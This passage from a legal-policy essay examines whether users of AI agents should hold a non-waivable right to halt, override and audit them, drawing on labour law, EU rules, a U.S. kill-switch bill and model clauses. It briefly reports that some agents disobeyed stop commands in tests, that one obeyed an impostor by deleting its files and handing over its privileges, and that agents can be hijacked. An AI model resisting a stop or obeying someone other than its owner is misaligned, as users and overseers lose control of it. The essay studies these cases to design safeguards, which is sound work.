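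In *Oubre v. Entergy Operations* (1998), the employer gave a worker 14 days to consider a release and no time to revoke it. She signed, received $6,258 and then sued. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the release didn't bar her age claim and that she didn't have to return the money before suing. Many dismissed workers will already have spent the money, and employers might break the rules if they could count on workers being unable to repay it. Porat and Sugarman's rule, by contrast, requires people to return what they received before they can revoke. Repayment would be harmless to a user who had saved $3 but hard on someone who had already spent a large payment.

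The 1990 Act doesn't let a worker waive claims that arise after she signs a waiver. If a legislature copied the whole Act for AI agents, users could settle complaints about past mistakes but couldn't promise not to halt an agent, so the investor still couldn't have her lock.

A legislature could instead copy only the procedure. The investor would receive a separate document explaining the lock, three weeks to consider it, and another seven days after signing before the lock took effect. Like any delay before a lock begins, this would guard against a hidden clause or a sudden impulse, but not against problems that arose in the third month.

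Formalities like these also discourage trivial waivers. An employer will go through them to settle a claim worth thousands of dollars, but a provider that saves $5 when a user promises not to halt her shopping agent probably won't bother. The formalities would be less of a deterrent if the provider could automate them with a few screens and a countdown.

### Who should start with the right?

*Human Behavior and the Law of Work* (Sunstein, 2001) describes three basic options for employment law. The employer can have a right that it may bargain away, the worker can have a right that she may bargain away, or the worker can have a right that she can't give up. The first option adds a new possibility for AI agents, in which the provider would decide when an agent stops unless the user negotiated for that power.

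Sunstein doubts that people always bargain their way to the same result whichever side the default rule favors, because workers dislike losing something more than they value gaining it. Suppose a user would pay only $2 for the power to halt her agent but would want $8 to give it up, and her halts would cost the provider $5 on average. If the provider starts with control, her $2 isn't enough to buy it, and if she starts with control, the provider won't pay $8 to avoid a $5 cost. Whoever starts with the power keeps it, even though the law allows them to trade it.

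People also often don't know the legal rules. In the 1990s, the law professor Pauline Kim asked unemployed workers in Missouri whether an employer could lawfully fire someone out of personal dislike. It generally could, but about nine in ten thought it couldn't. Users may likewise assume they can always stop their agents, and so see no reason to bargain for that right. If they start with the right, the provider has to ask them to give it up, and they learn from the request that something is at stake. But they won't learn this from a request on page 30 of the standard terms, so this advantage depends on the waiver being separate and visible.

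Sunstein also thinks workers may be too optimistic, which is the mistake that leads a shopper to sell the power to halt too cheaply.

In *Switching the Default Rule*, published the following year, Sunstein gives some familiar reasons for going further and banning waiver: harm to third parties, poorly informed workers and redistribution. Gruber's study makes redistribution a doubtful reason for a ban in the case of AI agents. Poor information can justify a default rule with strict conditions for waiver at first, and a ban if those fail. Better information wouldn't help the small firm's customers, so from the start a firm should not be able to waive its power to stop its agent from billing them twice.

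### When software manages the worker

About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, for companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that use software to assign jobs, set pay and dismiss people. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, regulates these automated decisions, and most of those rules also protect self-employed couriers and drivers.

Suppose a delivery app's software flags a courier for fraud. Under Article 10 of the directive, only a human can decide to suspend or terminate her account. The platform must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, and a contact person she can discuss it with. If she asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the original decision or, if that is impossible, compensate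 her.

Such reviews matter because software makes many mistakes. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

The courier can't override the software herself. That power belongs to the platform's staff, who must have the training and authority to use it. The platform can't dismiss them for doing so. If AI users had only these protections, they would have to ask the provider to stop an agent and wait for an answer. Two weeks is a long wait for a courier without income, and an agent could spend a user's savings in that time. The protection against dismissal is still worth copying, because a support worker may hesitate to halt an agent that earns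 the provider a fee on every trade.

The directive's rules on information are more useful for audit. Workers can ask at any time about the main factors behind automated decisions, and courts must be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. A provider could therefore keep its log secret from competitors while still disclosing it to a user who needs it to prove her claim.

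The directive also makes it harder for companies to avoid their obligations by mislabeling workers. Whether a courier is an employee depends mainly on how she works, whatever her contract calls her. If the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls her, the law presumes that she is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. A law on AI agents would similarly need to judge contract terms by their effect, since a provider could replace a no-halt clause with a "minimum service period" that did the same thing.

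Countries may let unions and employers agree on different arrangements for some of these protections, such as safety assessments and consultation, as long as the arrangements respect workers' overall protection. They may not do this for human oversight or review. Users of AI agents have no union to negotiate such arrangements for them, although a consumer organization might negotiate with a large provider.

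Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), published two days after the deadline. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and a few already had laws that covered parts of the directive. Just before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. In *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026), unions warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labor laws.

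On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Until they do, a courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on whatever other law applies. That law can be strong, as in August 2026, when Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to fire drivers.

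### Leaving a job and leaving an agent

The argument from unequal bargaining power is weaker for most users than it was for the night watchman, because a family that cancels its shopping agent can go back to buying its own groceries, while a worker who walks out may lose the wages that pay her rent. The argument is stronger for a firm that can't send invoices without its agent, or for someone with a disability who relies on an agent to deal with her bank.

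The Court's concern about competition applies only partly to AI agents. If users don't notice a no-halt clause, a provider that includes one can save $5 per user and undercut rivals that let users halt their agents. But if users understand the clause and prefer the lower price, the provider is competing fairly. One family's waiver also doesn't lower its neighbors' standard of living, the way cheap labor at one factory can lower wages at another.

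The ban on retaliation applies much better to AI agents. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in a dozen countries accepted unsafe rides because refusing could hurt their ratings and put their accounts at risk. A user might similarly leave a faulty agent running if she could lose access to years of saved messages and preferences by halting it. A provider should be free to end a discount that depended on her not halting the agent, just as the warehouse worker loses her overtime pay, but it shouldn't be free to lock her account.

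Being able to leave also protects a user less than it protects a worker, because a worker who quits stops supplying her labor. If a user cancels her subscription on Friday, the agent may still have her card details and an order scheduled for Monday. Leaving can substitute for the power to halt only if it also ends the agent's access and cancels its pending tasks.

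## Do AI laws secure a stop, and would a legal right work in practice?

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk AI system to build it so that the person overseeing the system can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and halt it in a safe state.

A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it serves a listed purpose, such as screening job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan. The list doesn't include buying groceries or trading shares with one's own money, so most shopping and trading agents fall outside Article 14, however much money they handle.

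Even with a high-risk system, the Act gives the stop button to people appointed by the organization using it, which the Act calls the "deployer". Someone who uses AI for personal purposes isn't a deployer. If the small firm with the invoice agent also used an agent to rank job applicants, one of its managers could stop that agent. The applicants couldn't, though they could ask for an explanation and complain to a regulator.

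Article 26(5) turns the firm's power to stop into a duty by requiring a deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that even proper use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A promise to a business partner to keep the hiring agent running could hardly excuse the firm from that duty, so Article 26(5) probably works as a narrow ban on waiver, of the kind justified by harm to outsiders. It doesn't help a firm that wants to stop an agent for wasting the firm's own money. Perez also points out that the Act gives the deployer no independent means of finding the risks it must act on.

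These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

Rules for other machines put the stop closer to the person who relies on it. Since 2016, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic has accepted a driver-assistance system if it meets international technical standards or if the driver can override it or switch it off. A carmaker whose system meets the standards therefore doesn't need to provide an override. The EU's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, required a way to interrupt programs that automatically carry out data-sharing agreements, a type of "smart contract". In 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing that requirement. Both rules concern product design, which makes them harder to avoid than a right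 that exists only in a contract. For example, if a car must have an override, the driver can't sign it away when she buys the car.

### Stops for governments and companies

Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system while it is running. The others mostly apply to a service or its use. A California law, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made.

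None of the stopping provisions that Perez describes gives consumers the right to halt their own agents, such as one that is buying too many groceries. In South Korea, the head of a central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. In Vietnam, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and the authorities can also demand a suspension or recall.

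The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would create a stop of this kind for the largest AI systems. A Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced it in July, and it had not become law when Perez wrote in October. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. They would have to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off particular accounts and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to act, and companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

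A fault in an ordinary agent would rarely count as an incident under the bill. Unintended conduct counts if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. If a faulty shopping agent wasted $500 for each of 150,000 families, the total would be $75 million, which is below that threshold. Interference with a lawful instruction to shut the technology down also counts, whatever the damage. A user might argue that her "stop" was such an instruction, but the bill seems to cover shutting down a whole system, not one customer's agent.

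The bill would entitle users only to notice, "to the extent practicable", of an order that affects them. It wouldn't help them audit their agents either, because nonpublic information that companies give the government under the bill would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. A user therefore couldn't request the official file in place of her agent's log.

### A proposal for consumers' agents

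The European Law Institute, a nonprofit that drafts proposals for legislation, has written rules for consumers' AI agents, which it calls digital assistants. Its members adopted the 25 articles in April 2025, according to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules have no legal force unless a legislature enacts them.

Article 6 covers consumer control. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), a supplier must use a confirmation model or an objection model, or let consumers opt out entirely. Presumably, an agent using the confirmation model asks before it buys, while one using the objection model announces the purchase and goes ahead unless the user objects.

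Whether an agent must ask first or only give notice matters to the family whose agent bought a $640 coffee machine. They would have refused if it had asked. If it had only announced the purchase an hour ahead, the outcome would have depended on whether anyone checked a phone in that time. Confirmation would not help the investor who wants a lock, because an agent that asks her permission for each trade during a crash gives her repeated chances to panic.

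Both models let a user cancel a single purchase, but the agent can then propose another. In the institute's summary, opting out could mean switching the agent off, which might fill that gap, or skipping the confirmations, which would let a user give up the protection. A legislature that adopted the idea would at least need to stop providers from using their standard terms to opt users out of confirmations.

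Article 22 addresses failures of control by limiting how far an agent's actions bind the consumer if the agent departs from what she could reasonably expect. Suppose a consumer halts her agent at noon and it orders a $900 sofa at one o'clock. She could hardly have expected that, so she would have a good argument that she needn't pay. Agency law would protect her less, because it often protects a seller who hasn't heard that the agent's authority has ended.

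At the institute's webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang worried about fairness to sellers when agents behave unpredictably. The furniture shop in this example did nothing wrong and had no way to know about the halt. The rules may help it somewhat, since they also cover suppliers' liability to third parties. But that liability adds to another of Tang's concerns, that some of the liability provisions may burden suppliers enough to discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, similarly cautioned that some of the rules may impose overly rigid obligations.

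These criticisms are stronger against requiring confirmation for every small purchase than against Article 22. Constant confirmation would remove much of the reason to use an agent, but a provider can avoid the sofa problem by building a stop that works. Tang also doubted that the rules depart from agency law by treating agents as tools, because the rules contain many agent-like features. Whether the law treats the AI as a tool or an agent matters less to a user whose stop button has failed than who has to pay for the sofa.

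The rules protect only consumers. The institute is working with UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, on *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, which will also cover businesses. The project runs until March 2027. Because these will be model terms, a bakery would benefit only if its provider chose to use them.

Christoph Busch, one of the scholars who led the drafting of the 2025 rules, also wants binding legislation. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* reports his proposals for the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the European Commission has been preparing. He would require agents to show users what they are doing, let a human override them and keep logs. These requirements would come close to the stop right, provided users may also read the logs.

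### What happened in 1,213 incidents

If companies and officials usually stopped harmful AI in time, users might not need their own right to stop it. Perez looked for evidence of whether they do in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses. Two AI models from rival companies, Claude and Codex, each classified 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers, and Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had set in advance. He then excluded incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

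In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing interrupted the system while it was causing harm. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete as a stop.

The 80% figure is a poor guide to how often users stop a faulty agent. If a user spots a wrong order and halts her agent in time, she has little reason to report it to a database of AI harms. Perez also has no separate category for stops by users. Of the 241 stops he found, 32 came from technical cutoffs inside the system, and companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers were responsible for the rest.

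In 340 of the 972 incidents in which nobody stopped the system, someone could have. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal authority to use or compel it, or nobody had built the technical means.

| Type of system | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agent | 5 | 30 |

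Overall, the missing element was legal in 506 incidents, but in the 35 agent cases it was nearly always technical. A legal right to stop alone would have addressed the problem in only five of the agent cases. This suggests that a right to halt needs a matching duty to build the control.

But few of these agents resemble a shopping agent. Of the 30 without technical means, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. The mall robot lacked the ability to detect a hazard in real time, which is much harder to supply than a way to block a payment card. The classification is also uncertain. Before Perez resolved the differences, the two models' labels for whether a stop was feasible matched in only about 60% of incidents, and their labels for autonomy were less reliable than those for what stopped the system. The number in the table's first row is also high in large part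 because Perez treated deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem.

### Why a working button may not be enough

On February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator, but McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, Perez reports, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked, but it suggests that people need to know about a control before an emergency.

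A user of an AI agent is usually worse placed than those riders, because she isn't there to see the accident. If she checks at nine and again at noon, an agent that trades every minute can make 180 trades in between. When she does look, each step may seem reasonable even though together they have taken the agent far from its task. Automatic warnings would make a right to halt much more useful, as long as they were rare enough for users to take them seriously. In one experiment that Perez cites, a monitoring program caught about 95% of an agent's violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened.

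Once a user presses "stop", the command may not reach every part of the system. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent:

- the model
- its connections to outside services
- the server that runs the agent's program
- the servers that run the model
- the processors
- the power supply

Several firms may control a single AI agent. Suppose a family uses a shopping agent whose provider rents the model from one company and the server from another, then goes out of business. The agent might keep shopping until payments for the model or server stop, and the family's right to halt it would be against a company that no longer responds. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on the technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act, but it doesn't settle what they owe each other when the system has to stop.

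Stopping an agent can also destroy the evidence of what it did. Cutting the power to a server may corrupt the agent's log, which a user who has halted a faulty agent needs to get her money back. The log may be incomplete anyway, because the model company, the agent's provider and the shop each record only their own part of a purchase. The Kill Switch bill would make companies preserve their technical records when the government orders a stop. A user's right to halt needs a similar rule, because halting an agent could otherwise weaken her right to audit.

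Some tasks are dangerous to abandon halfway. If a user halts her agent after it has cancelled her old car insurance but before it has bought a new policy, she is uninsured and may not know it. Similarly, abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can release the gas that the operators were trying to contain, so trained staff shut it down in a set order. The AI Act's "safe state" seems to reflect this concern, but the Act doesn't define the term.

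For the insurance agent, the provider could arrange the steps so that a policy is always in force. Other tasks may need a short wind-down to finish or reverse a step, but the provider could prolong it to earn more fees, and if someone has hijacked the agent, the user doesn't want it to finish anything. In most cases, it would be enough to warn the user that an immediate stop may leave the task half done and then let her choose, although a panicking user may choose badly.

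An agent may also disobey a stop command, as some models have in controlled tests, so the stop control has to be somewhere the agent can't change it.

An agent can also obey the wrong person. In one case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Providers therefore need to check who is asking, or a law meant to give users control could make it easier for impostors to take it. The check can be light for a simple halt, since a mistaken one usually does little harm, but should be stricter for a request to see the log or change the agent's instructions.

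### Void clauses still deter people

Even if a legislature makes the right to halt non-waivable, a provider could leave "you may not stop this agent before the end of the month" in its terms. The fraud studies by Furth-Matzkin and Sommers suggest that a user who finds the void clause may still obey it.

Research on leases and jobs supports the same conclusion. *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin, 2019) found that when a lease wrongly assigned tenants costs that the law puts on the landlord, the tenants were more likely to bear them. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) studied American workers who had signed non-compete agreements, which forbid them to join a rival employer. These workers changed jobs less often even in states whose courts don't enforce such agreements, and many gave the agreement as a reason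 for turning down a competitor's offer.

Workers who sign non-competes may differ from other workers in ways that also affect how often they change jobs. The comparison with AI agents is also inexact, because someone who defies a landlord or an employer risks a confrontation, while a user with a working stop button can just press it. A void clause would probably do the most damage when a user has to ask the provider's staff for help and they quote the clause to her.

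Even if a void clause has only a modest effect on users, it could be expensive for them. In the earlier shopping agent example, halting a faulty agent saves the user $400 and costs the provider $100. If the provider has 100,000 users and 5% of them need to halt the agent, that is 5,000 people. If the void clause persuades half of them to leave it running, those 2,500 users lose $1 million in total and the provider saves $250,000. A law that only voids the clause gives the provider no reason to remove it.

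A law could instead prohibit providers from including the clause and fine those that do. A regulator could then act as soon as it read the terms, before any agent had malfunctioned, and no user would have to know her rights or go to court. The fine would have to account for the chance that a provider isn't caught. If the regulator catches one such provider in four, the fine must exceed $1 million to outweigh a gain of $250,000.

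Prohibition works best for clauses that plainly forbid users to halt, override or audit their agents. It is riskier for fees charged for stopping an agent midway, because a provider can't always tell in advance whether a court will find a fee of, say, $40 too high. The threat of a large fine might then deter the provider from recovering real costs. For these fees, it may be enough for a court to strike out the excessive part and order a refund.

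## What form could the rule take?

A legislature could adopt at least three rules between banning waivers and leaving everything to contract. The family with the shopping agent, the investor who wants a lock and the small firm with a lender would fare differently under each.

The simplest rule is free waiver, which lets a user sign away the power to halt her agent, either in a negotiated contract or by clicking "accept". Afterwards she can do only what the contract allows, unless another law releases her, and she bears the loss if the agent goes wrong. This rule never blocks a deal that both sides understand, but it also enforces clauses that one side has never seen.

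A guarded default lets a user give up the power to override or halt an agent only in a separate document, after a plain explanation and a waiting period. The waiver then binds her for the agreed term, and she bears the same losses as she would if waivers were unrestricted. The provider pays for the formalities, which would eliminate most unread waivers but wouldn't help with faults that appear later.

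Revocable surrender, which Porat and Sugarman call limited inalienability, lets a user sign any waiver and take it back later if she returns what she got for it. If a provider took $36 off a year's subscription in exchange for the waiver and she revokes it after four months, it would be fair for her to return $24, for the remaining eight months. The other party bears any other loss. She doesn't have to foresee anything when she signs, but nobody can rely on her promise. A lender that gave her an interest discount for a waiver could lose heavily, since getting the discount back wouldn't recover the loan.

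A paid-halt rule voids any promise not to halt an agent but lets the user agree to compensate others for losses the halt actually causes. This discourages wasteful halts, but losses are hard to prove, and the charge can deter users with little money from halting.

A flat ban rules out both waivers of the right to halt an agent and charges for using that right, so a user can always halt the agent for free. The provider or lender bears the cost and probably passes it on to all its customers. People can understand this rule without reading a contract, and it leaves nothing to argue about in an emergency. But it also lets users abandon work that others have half finished, and no one can get a binding lock, even by paying for it.

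The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, comes close to a flat ban. Senator Mark Warner released it as a discussion draft in June and introduced it in July. It covers agents that act for users on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers. Under the draft, an agent may not act against its user's directions or reasonable expectations, and neither a contract nor "any form of user consent" can waive that duty. An agent that kept buying after its user told it to stop would breach the duty, so a promise not to halt it would probably be void. The draft doesn't mention fees for halting, so a provider might still try to charge one.

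### Three cases under five rules

| Rule | Family's shopping agent | Investor's year-long lock | Firm's promise to its lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free waiver | Can't halt until the month ends | Holds, even against a hijacked agent | Holds, even if the agent bills customers twice |
| Guarded default | Can halt, since the provider is unlikely to bother with the formalities | Holds after a waiting period, even against a hijacked agent | Holds, even if the agent bills customers twice |
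| Revocable surrender | Can halt after taking back the waiver | Fails when she changes her mind | Fails if the firm gives back the interest discount |
| Paid halt | Can halt and owes almost nothing | Fails, because the charge is too small to deter her | Firm can halt but owes the lender its loss |
| Flat ban | Can halt for free | Void | Void, so the loan costs more or isn't available |

The table doesn't account for other laws that might void a waiver. The family can halt its agent under every rule except free waiver, so its case gives little reason to prefer one protective rule over another.

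Only free waiver and the guarded default give the investor the lock she wants, and under both, the lock also stops her from dealing with a hijacker. A paid halt wouldn't keep her from halting the agent, because the charge is too small. If the agent costs $10 a month and she halts it with nine months left, the provider can claim at most $90.

A paid halt does not protect the lender when the firm has run out of money, which is when the firm is most tempted to redirect its customers' payments.

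These two cases are hard because a promise not to override or halt an agent stops users from responding to a fault as well as from acting on a change of mind. A better arrangement would hold users to the promise if they change their minds but let them step in if there is a fault.

### The lender needs the money, not the agent

Thirty days' notice before the firm redirects its customers' payments would help the lender, and the firm could still stop the invoices at once.

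The firm could also promise to appoint a replacement agent whenever it halts the old one. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) wants users to be able to change agents freely and keep their access to platforms, which would make such a promise easier to honor. But a replacement won't fix a problem that the old agent didn't cause. For example, if the firm's customer list contains each name twice, the new agent will also bill everyone twice.

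A neutral third party works best here. Customers pay into a bank account that neither the firm nor the lender controls alone, and the bank sends the lender its share. The firm can then halt, correct or replace its agent without touching the lender's money. If the bank charges $50 a month, the arrangement costs $600 a year, less than the $1,000 in extra interest the lender in the earlier example would charge for the risk. The firm would still have to promise to keep invoicing its customers by some means, but it can do that without promising to keep a faulty program running.

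### The investor needs a narrower agent

A replacement agent doesn't help a panicking investor, because she doesn't want any agent buying shares. The three-day wait before she can sell or cancel the plan helps more, as long as she can pause the agent at once, but a crash can last longer than three days.

A neutral reviewer could decide whether to release an investor from the lock. The agent would pause when she asked, and the reviewer would check its log for anything except $100 purchases after a 2% fall. If the reviewer found nothing else, the agent would resume. If a review costs $80 and one locked investor in ten asks for one each year, reviews add $8 per locked investor to the product's yearly price. The reviewer can't be someone the provider chooses and pays, and the investor would have to list in advance any personal reasons for release, such as losing her job.

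Limiting what the agent can do in the first place would be cheaper. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) suggests mandatory "circuit-breakers", such as a rule that a person must confirm any transaction above a certain value. The investor's broker could go further and reject every order from the agent except a $100 purchase of the chosen stock, at most once a day. A hijacker could then do little more than make her planned purchases at the wrong times. There are about 250 trading days in a year, so the agent could spend at most about $25,000 a year, and she would know that limit when she signed.

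This makes the lock much safer, but it could still harm her if the company whose shares she is buying turns out to be a fraud. She would also need a separate limit on selling.

### Canceling, redirecting and looking

A user who halts an agent asks the provider to do less, but one who overrides an instruction may be asking it to do something else. Suppose a user pays $12 a month for a grocery agent and then tells it to plan a trip to Japan. If she had a non-waivable right to replace any instruction, the provider would have to plan her trip for the same $12.

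Canceling an instruction doesn't raise this problem, because it is a halt on a smaller scale. The law could protect canceling as strongly as halting and let the contract govern new instructions. The U.S. Senate draft allows this distinction, since it forbids an agent to act against its user's directions but doesn't expressly require the agent to carry out every new one.

Canceling can still do harm when one instruction depends on another. If the small firm cancels "send the lender its share" but not "collect the invoices", it keeps the lender's money. Canceling one instruction is therefore riskier for the lender than halting the agent, which is another reason to have a bank divide the payments.

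A short text log is easy to keep, and a provider can show it to the user while hiding its source code and the wording of its instructions to the model, which it may reasonably want to keep private. The log needn't explain the model's reasoning. Reliable explanations of that kind don't exist yet, according to an analysis described in PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*.

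Payments from sellers are harder to address because the provider whose agent bought at $450 instead of $425 might call its deal with the seller a trade secret. The provider could keep the amount confidential, but the user needs to know that the deal exists. Busch points out that Article 12 of the European Law Institute's model rules for consumers already requires providers to disclose possible conflicts of interest.

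Privacy is a problem within a household too. If a couple shares a shopping agent, each can see from a full log what the other has bought, which could spoil a surprise gift or help an abusive partner monitor the other. Each person should see the instructions they gave and the results, and whoever pays should see the totals.

### Should firms be able to waive more?

A law that protected every business would void the promise the small firm negotiated with its lender, but exempting all businesses would leave no protection for the bakery that clicked through standard terms.

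A legislature could draw the line by size and treat firms with fewer than ten employees as consumers. This rule would be easy to apply, but it would get some cases wrong. A six-person firm that had negotiated a loan with a lawyer's help couldn't make a binding promise not to halt an agent, while a hospital with 2,000 staff could lose its power to halt one through a clause nobody there had read. A better test would be whether the parties negotiated the waiver individually. Courts would have to settle some disputes about that, but a signed document that names the agent, the power given up, the end date and the price would prevent many.

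Firms have little reason to waive audit, because they need the records to answer their customers' complaints.

Small firms may also get model terms for automated contracts. In April 2026 the European Commission sought experts to help draft them, with particular attention to smaller businesses, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Experts to advise on AI-automated contract templates sought by EU Commission*.

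### What the ELI and UNCITRAL draft covers

The European Law Institute (ELI) is writing model terms with UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law body, for two businesses that trade through automated systems, such as a bakery and its flour supplier. The working draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), is dated May 28, and the institute has not yet approved it. The terms cover the systems' settings, which systems the parties may use, whether the resulting contracts are valid, and who is bound by what a system does. None of them gives a firm a right against its own provider to halt, override or audit an agent.

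The last of these terms matters after a halt. Suppose the bakery tries to halt its agent at noon, the stop fails, and at one o'clock the agent orders the usual 200 kilograms of flour. The draft offers terms that release a firm from an "unexpected outcome" and gives three possible definitions of that phrase. If the test is whether the order falls outside the purposes in the contract, the bakery probably has to pay, because the contract was for ordinary flour orders. If the test is what both parties could reasonably expect, the supplier again has the better argument. The bakery does best if the test is whether the system deviated from the settings its user chose, provided that a halt counts as a setting.

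Two versions of the term also require the bakery to tell the supplier promptly that it doesn't want to be bound, and under one of them the bakery loses its protection if it is late. If the firms have no agreement, UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting attributes the order to the firm that uses the system, and that firm can't avoid the order merely because the result was unexpected. The bakery could still argue that it had withdrawn the agent's authority, since UNCITRAL doesn't present its model law as a complete set of rules. It would be simpler to add a sentence to the model terms saying that neither firm is bound by an order its agent places after the other firm has received notice of a halt.

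### An illustrative clause

A statute that drew on these ideas might read as follows.

1. Halt. Despite any agreement, a user may at any time halt an AI agent or cancel an instruction it has not carried out. The provider must supply a control that works without its staff. Any company that has given the agent access to an account must end that access when it learns of the halt.
2. Completed acts. A halt does not undo what the agent has already done. If the user has to pay for something the agent does after she halts it, the provider must reimburse her.
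3. Notice. The provider must promptly tell every counterparty with which the agent has an open order or standing arrangement. A counterparty that has received notice cannot hold the user to the agent's later acts.
4. Charges. The provider may recover a loss that the halt caused and that it could not avoid, up to a limit it stated before the user signed. It must stop the agent first. It may charge nothing if the agent was faulty, hijacked or harming others.
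5. Records. For two years, the provider must keep a record of the user's instructions, the offers the agent considered, its actions and any seller's payment that could have influenced it. The user may see the record within a day of asking. The provider may leave out source code and other people's private data. Only a separate request from the user permits earlier deletion.
6. Banned terms. A provider may not use a term that directly or indirectly removes these rights or penalizes their use. Such a term is void, and the rest of the contract stands. Choosing foreign law does not change this.
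7. Exceptions. In a separate document that states the most she could lose, a consumer may lock an agent for up to a year if her bank or broker blocks everything outside the locked instructions. A firm may promise a counterparty not to halt an agent or cancel an instruction, if they negotiated the promise individually. Neither promise applies while the agent is faulty, hijacked or harming others.

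The first paragraph takes its opening words from agency law and its duty on account holders from the American rule on stopping bank payments. The U.S. Senate draft includes an easy method of revocation and a way to pass revocations on to platforms, but it says only that a platform "may" then refuse the agent access, while this paragraph requires the platform to do so. The trip to Japan illustrates why the paragraph covers canceling an instruction but not replacing one.

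Letting completed acts stand follows European data law and the bank payment rule. Making the provider reimburse the user for later acts is mostly new. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that Warner's bill, as introduced, doesn't divide such losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers. The provider is the sensible choice to bear them because it can repair the stop control, unlike a shop that ships the agent's order in good faith.

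Agency law leaves the principal to warn outsiders. The clause gives that job to the provider because it already has the list of open orders. Busch raises the idea of a "withdrawal API", which would let software withdraw from a purchase without a button. Halt notices could use the same channel, but they won't reach every shop that way, because an agent that operates the user's own browser may look like an ordinary customer. The provider may have to email those shops instead.

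The rule on charges resembles the rule that a principal owes damages for dismissing a human agent early. The ban on charging for a faulty agent has less precedent and will cause disputes, because a provider will sometimes blame the user's instructions. The parties can settle those disputes after the agent has stopped.

The U.S. Senate draft also requires real-time records that the user can see on request, except those she has told the agent to delete. A provider could exploit that exception with a box that users tick without thinking, so the clause requires a separate request to delete records. The two-year period is a guess at how long an overcharge might go unnoticed.

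The rule could borrow from the European Union's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, which keeps the rest of a contract in force when one of its terms is banned. The directive also protects consumers when a contract chooses non-European law but has a close connection with a member state. The Senate draft counts each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines, so a forbidden clause in 100,000 contracts could lead to very large fines. This approach suits a clause that plainly bars users from halting an agent, but it would be too harsh for a charge that turned out to be slightly too high. Users should also be able to sue for themselves. PYMNTS reports a concern that the Federal Trade Commission, which would enforce the Senate bill, has become less independent since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners.

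The exceptions are the least tested part. Agency law has long allowed irrevocable powers that secure a debt, but the firm's exception is wider and covers any promise the parties have negotiated. The consumer's lock has no close precedent in the rules on human agents. It is also safe only if banks and brokers offer narrow enough limits, so a legislature might reasonably wait until they do.
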